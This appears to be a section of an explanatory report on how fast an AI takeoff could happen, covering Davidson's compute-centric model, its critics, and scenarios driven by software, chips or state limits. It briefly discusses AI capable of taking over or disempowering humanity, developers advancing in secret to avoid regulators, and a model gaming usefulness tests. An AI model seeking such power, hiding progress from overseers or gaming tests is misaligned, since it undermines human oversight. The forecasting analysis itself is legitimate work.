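The argument also depends on the leading companies slowing down once the danger becomes clear, because extra months are supposed to be most valuable then. Amodei says that time has come. If a month now is worth ten before the takeoff, Anthropic's six-week postponement is worth more than a year of earlier delay, but only if its researchers spend those weeks on safety and its rivals don't use them to catch up.

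## How the factors combine to set the speed

Adding up the delays that research, hardware, governments and safety work might cause would overstate the length of a takeoff, because some of those delays run at the same time. Suppose a developer needs four things before it can use its next generation of AI: 6 months of research, 18 months to get chips, 12 months to get permits for a data centre, and 6 months of safety tests. If each step can start only when the one before it ends, the developer waits 42 months. If all four start on the same day, it waits 18, because only the longest delay counts. Cutting the research to 1 month would shorten the first wait to 37 months but leave the second at 18.

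Real projects fall somewhere in between. A company can order chips and apply for permits while its researchers work, but it can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. The last column puts the tests at the end and lets everything else overlap:

| Change | All in sequence | All in parallel | Tests last, the rest in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 months | 18 months | 24 months |
| Research takes 1 month instead of 6 | 37 | 18 | 24 |
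| Tests take 1 month instead of 6 | 37 | 18 | 19 |
| Chips take 9 months instead of 18 | 33 | 12 | 18 |

When testing comes last, shortening it by five months brings the AI into use five months sooner, but shortening the research by five months makes no difference. Halving the wait for chips saves six months rather than nine, because the permits then become the longest wait.

A developer may also be able to skip some steps. If better software gives the same improvement on existing chips, the company doesn't need the new chips or the permits, and it waits 12 months. Other obstacles, such as ideas getting harder to find, make a step take longer each time it is repeated. Some research has to be done in order, so extra AI researchers can shorten it only so far.

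### Davidson's 2023 model

Davidson's compute-centric model, which he developed for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was an early attempt to combine many of these factors in one calculation. It treats takeoff as a journey:

takeoff time ≈ distance / average speed

The distance is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than to train AI that can do 20% of them. Davidson's best guess was 10,000 times as much, but he thought anything from 10 to 100 million times was plausible.

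Davidson's evidence was indirect. OpenAI used about 300 times as much computing power to train GPT-3 as GPT-2, and he guessed that crossing the gap might take two more improvements of that size, or roughly a 100,000-fold increase. The link between brain size and IQ in humans suggested an increase closer to 100-fold, but that comparison treats intelligence as a single scale, whereas AI may be far better at some tasks than others. Davidson pointed out that machines may have taken over more than 80% of the cognitive tasks people did in 1700, when most people farmed, using methods that are far from able to automate the rest.

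The speed is how fast the effective compute of the largest training run grows. It has three drivers: better algorithms, more calculations per dollar, and more spending on training. Davidson expected investment to accelerate after a "wake-up", when AI could readily do about 6% of cognitive tasks and investors saw what it was worth. His estimate of takeoff time changed as he added detail:

| What the calculation includes | Takeoff time |
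|---|---|
| Rising human investment only | 8 years |
| More of the bottlenecks on that investment | 12 years |
| AI's help with research and economic growth | 5 years |
| Simulations over a range of assumptions (median) | 4 years |
| The possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work | 3 years |

In the simplest version, effective compute grows about 3.2-fold a year on average, so a 10,000-fold increase takes eight years. AI's own help has the largest effect in the table, making takeoff about 2.5 times as fast.

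Davidson used a standard economic model to estimate how much AI could speed up research. If AI does a share x of research tasks, people can concentrate on the others, so research speeds up by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x). With unlimited AI labour and his best guess about bottlenecks, the factor could reach 1/(1 − x)³. Automating a fifth of the tasks would make research between 1.25 and about 2 times as fast, and automating three-quarters would make it between 4 and 64 times as fast. These are short-run gains, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

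Davidson then adjusted the results by eye for things he had left out. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* gives his probabilities, on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2100:

| Takeoff shorter than | All cognitive tasks | AI research tasks only | All cognitive tasks, if AGI takes 100,000 times less computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10% | Not given | Not given |
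| 1 year | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| 3 years | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| 10 years | 80% | 70% | 90% |

He warned that new arguments could easily change these figures, and he trusted the three-month figure least. His main estimate gave a 75% chance that takeoff would last more than a year, but it covers only the progress up to AI that can do all cognitive tasks. He thought superintelligence would probably follow within another year, unless people chose to go slower.

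### What has happened since, and what critics say

Several of Davidson's inputs now look much too slow. He guessed that the wake-up would come around 2034. In 2023, Astral Codex Ten already considered that far too late. Annual investment in AI was then in the tens of billions of dollars, a small fraction of what four companies alone are projected to invest in 2026. Davidson also assumed, to be conservative, that algorithms doubled in efficiency every two and a half years, but by 2025 he and Eth were using a doubling time of six months. His growth rates for spending and hardware imply that the supply of computing power would grow about 1.6-fold a year just after the wake-up, but it has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

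According to the AI Futures Project, updated figures move the model's central date for AGI from 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Faster growth in inputs also shortens the takeoff. If effective compute grows tenfold a year instead of 3.2-fold, the 10,000-fold gap takes four years to cross instead of eight. At that rate, an eight-year takeoff would require a 100-million-fold gap, the top of Davidson's range.

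Davidson expected AI to speed up AI research before it transformed the wider economy, and that prediction has held up well. He guessed that by the time AI could do 20% of all cognitive tasks, it would be making AI research roughly 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast, with a decent chance of more. By October 2026, according to Lifland and colleagues, AI had already raised Anthropic's overall pace about 1.7 times, which implies a larger effect on research alone. Davidson wrote in November that AI was speeding up research much more than he had expected, and he now thinks full automation is much closer.

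Yudkowsky's side of the debate rejects the starting point of Davidson's model. They think somebody could at any time invent a new kind of AI that works so much better than today's that comparisons of training compute would become irrelevant. Davidson estimated only about a 6% chance of a jump worth more than ten years of progress around human level, though he hadn't studied the question closely. His model can't settle this disagreement, because it describes progress within the present approach to AI.

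The model also leaves out things that could slow takeoff. It doesn't treat data as a separate input, and it omits the delay between developing an AI and using it. It uses a fixed list of tasks from 2020, although the economy keeps producing new ones. Davidson knew about these gaps and adjusted for them using his own judgment, which is a weak substitute for including them in the model.

Leaving out data weakens one of his conclusions. He found it hard to get a takeoff of more than ten years unless AGI needed at least 100 times as much computing power as his central estimate. That is true within the model, where AI needs only more effective compute to master further tasks. But if developers soon had enough computing power for every task, and AI still had to wait years for feedback on its work in medicine and management, the takeoff would be long even though AGI didn't need an extraordinary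 amount of computing power.

Another problem is that the model relies on many guesses. It has sixteen main parameters and about fifty others, and changing them one at a time can hide connections between them. For example, whatever makes the last tasks hard to automate might also discourage investors. Astral Codex Ten calls every number an educated guess at best, but reports that most changes move the dates without removing the acceleration.

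METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) avoids some of this by using eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. Most of its simulations show research output rising 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035, even if AI never fully automates coding or develops superhuman research judgement. Forecasts of very fast progress therefore don't depend on a complicated model. This supports Davidson only to a limited extent, though, because both forecasts assume that computing power keeps growing, which a long chip shortage or a government limit could prevent.

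### How one factor changes another

Expensive hardware slows AI directly and makes it easier to regulate. AI safety writers Greenblatt and Mallen consider a developer that would have to use AI to raise chip production more than tenfold above its trend before it could build AI capable of taking over the world. The developer might sell AI labour to ASML to speed up chipmaking. Everyone could then see that AI was transforming industry, and the new factories would take a long time to build. ASML and the Dutch government would also gain a say in what happened next.

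Governments lose that advantage if a developer can make the same progress in secret. Greenblatt and Mallen estimate about a 60% chance that this kind of AI arrives without such an expansion, if AI surpasses top human experts before 2040. A developer could do this by improving its software or by buying a larger share of existing chip production. At the time of their estimate, AI chips took up only about 15% of TSMC's most advanced production, so AI companies could in principle have increased their orders more than sixfold without a new factory. The shortages of 2026 have made it harder to buy a larger share, so better software is now the main way to advance quickly without attracting attention.

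A shortage of chips also gives companies more reason to spend on better algorithms, because an algorithm that halves the calculations needed is worth about as much to a company as doubling its chips. A hardware shortage or an export control therefore slows progress by less than the loss of chips alone would, unless researchers need those same chips for their experiments.

A pause on one input lets the others accumulate. A ban on large training runs can create a hardware overhang, and companies could also use the time to collect recordings of people's work and build practice tasks for the first large run afterwards. Safety research would accumulate too, and whether the pause made the world safer would depend partly on whether that research advanced enough to handle the larger jump in capabilities when large runs resumed.

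AI labour shortens some delays much more than others. It can write code, choose experiments and help design chips. Davidson's "wild guess" was that unlimited AGIs with no extra equipment could make hardware research progress about 100 times as fast. But a better chip design doesn't shorten a company's wait for gas turbines, and drafting a bill faster doesn't make a legislature vote sooner.

Slow learning in one area could delay AI research itself. In *AI Takeoff*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ronbodkin (2026) models research in three steps. Researchers test ideas on a small scale, run the best one on a large scale, and then find out whether a better score made the AI more useful in practice. AI can quickly learn which ideas work on a large scale, because experiments give clear answers. Learning which scores reflect real usefulness is harder, because usefulness is difficult to measure and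 a model can game the test.

If AI got better at both kinds of judgement equally fast, this model would predict AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by June 2027. If AI's judgement of usefulness improved only a sixth as fast, the predicted date would be February 2029. One slow skill could therefore delay this milestone by 20 months, which is a long time for a fast takeoff but far less than decades. The sixfold difference is an assumption, and a skill that AI could hardly improve at all would cause a longer delay.

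### Three possible combinations

The length of a takeoff depends on which delays developers can't avoid. The table below compares three combinations of factors, each over Davidson's 10,000-fold increase in effective compute. The speeds are invented.

| Combination | Assumption | Time for a 10,000-fold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Software gains suffice | Efficiency first doubles in a month, and each later doubling takes 13% less time | 6–7 months |
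| | Every doubling takes a month | 13 months |
| | Each doubling takes 15% longer than the last | 3 years |
| Experiments wait for chips | A quick tenfold software gain, then chips grow 2.5-fold and algorithms improve threefold a year | About 3½ years after the initial gain |
| | A quick tenfold software gain, then only chips improve matters | 7½ years after the initial gain |
| States restrict compute | Chip stocks stop growing, and algorithms improve threefold a year | 8 years |
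| | Chip stocks stop growing, and algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year | 23 years |

If software gains are enough to drive takeoff, it probably lasts between six months and three years. The time needed to build chip factories and power stations then hardly matters, but training time, safety tests and legal limits on using AI for research could still slow progress. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated a 30% chance of going from an AI that can replace a company's programmers to superintelligence within a year, and a 60% chance within three years. He thought automated work on hardware might also help, so his estimates don't reflect software gains alone.

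One early sign would be that progress inside AI companies kept speeding up even if research compute grew no faster than before. Another is how much AI speeds up programmers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* tracks this speed-up minus one, which doubles at each step as programmers go from working 1.5 times as fast to 2, 3 and then 5 times as fast. If that doubling continued, AI would soon be able to take over the company's coding.

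Revenue, which the same forecasters track, could give a false sense of security because a company might keep its best AI for its own research instead of selling it. Davidson gave a 15% chance that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy, not counting its work on AI research, when it first became able to disempower humanity.

If experiments have to wait for chips, takeoff starts with a burst of progress, then slows down, and probably lasts several years in all. In some of the AI Futures Project's simulations, the intelligence explosion stalls until developers get more computing power. Automating more of the coding then helps less and less, because the programs are ready long before there are chips to run them on.

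An early sign would be progress that jumps when a large data centre opens and levels off until the next one opens. Companies would gain little from adding AI researchers and would spend a growing share of their research budgets on chips. They would also have a strong reason to put AI to work for chipmakers and builders, and outsiders could see them doing it. An acceleration like the one METR found at Anthropic fits both this combination and the first, since both begin with AI making research faster.

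Takeoff could last a decade or more if states restrict compute and keep the restriction in place. Limits imposed by the United States alone might work for about a year before foreign developers caught up. Even a worldwide freeze on chip stocks would fail if software gains on existing chips were enough for a fast takeoff, and the first three rows of the table already assume no new chips. In that case, governments would also have to limit what companies do with the chips they have.

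Signs of a lasting restriction would include laws that let an agency change the limits without a new vote, and American and Chinese inspectors working in each other's data centres. Chip orders should also fall when training runs stop growing. If companies keep buying chips they can't use for training, they are probably preparing for a jump when the restriction ends.

The combination of factors that sets the speed can also change during a takeoff. Software gains might raise effective compute a hundredfold in a few months, until a shortage of chips slowed progress and gave governments several years to agree on limits. If governments limited chips first and researchers then found an algorithm that needed very few of them, the transition could be slow for years and very fast at the end.
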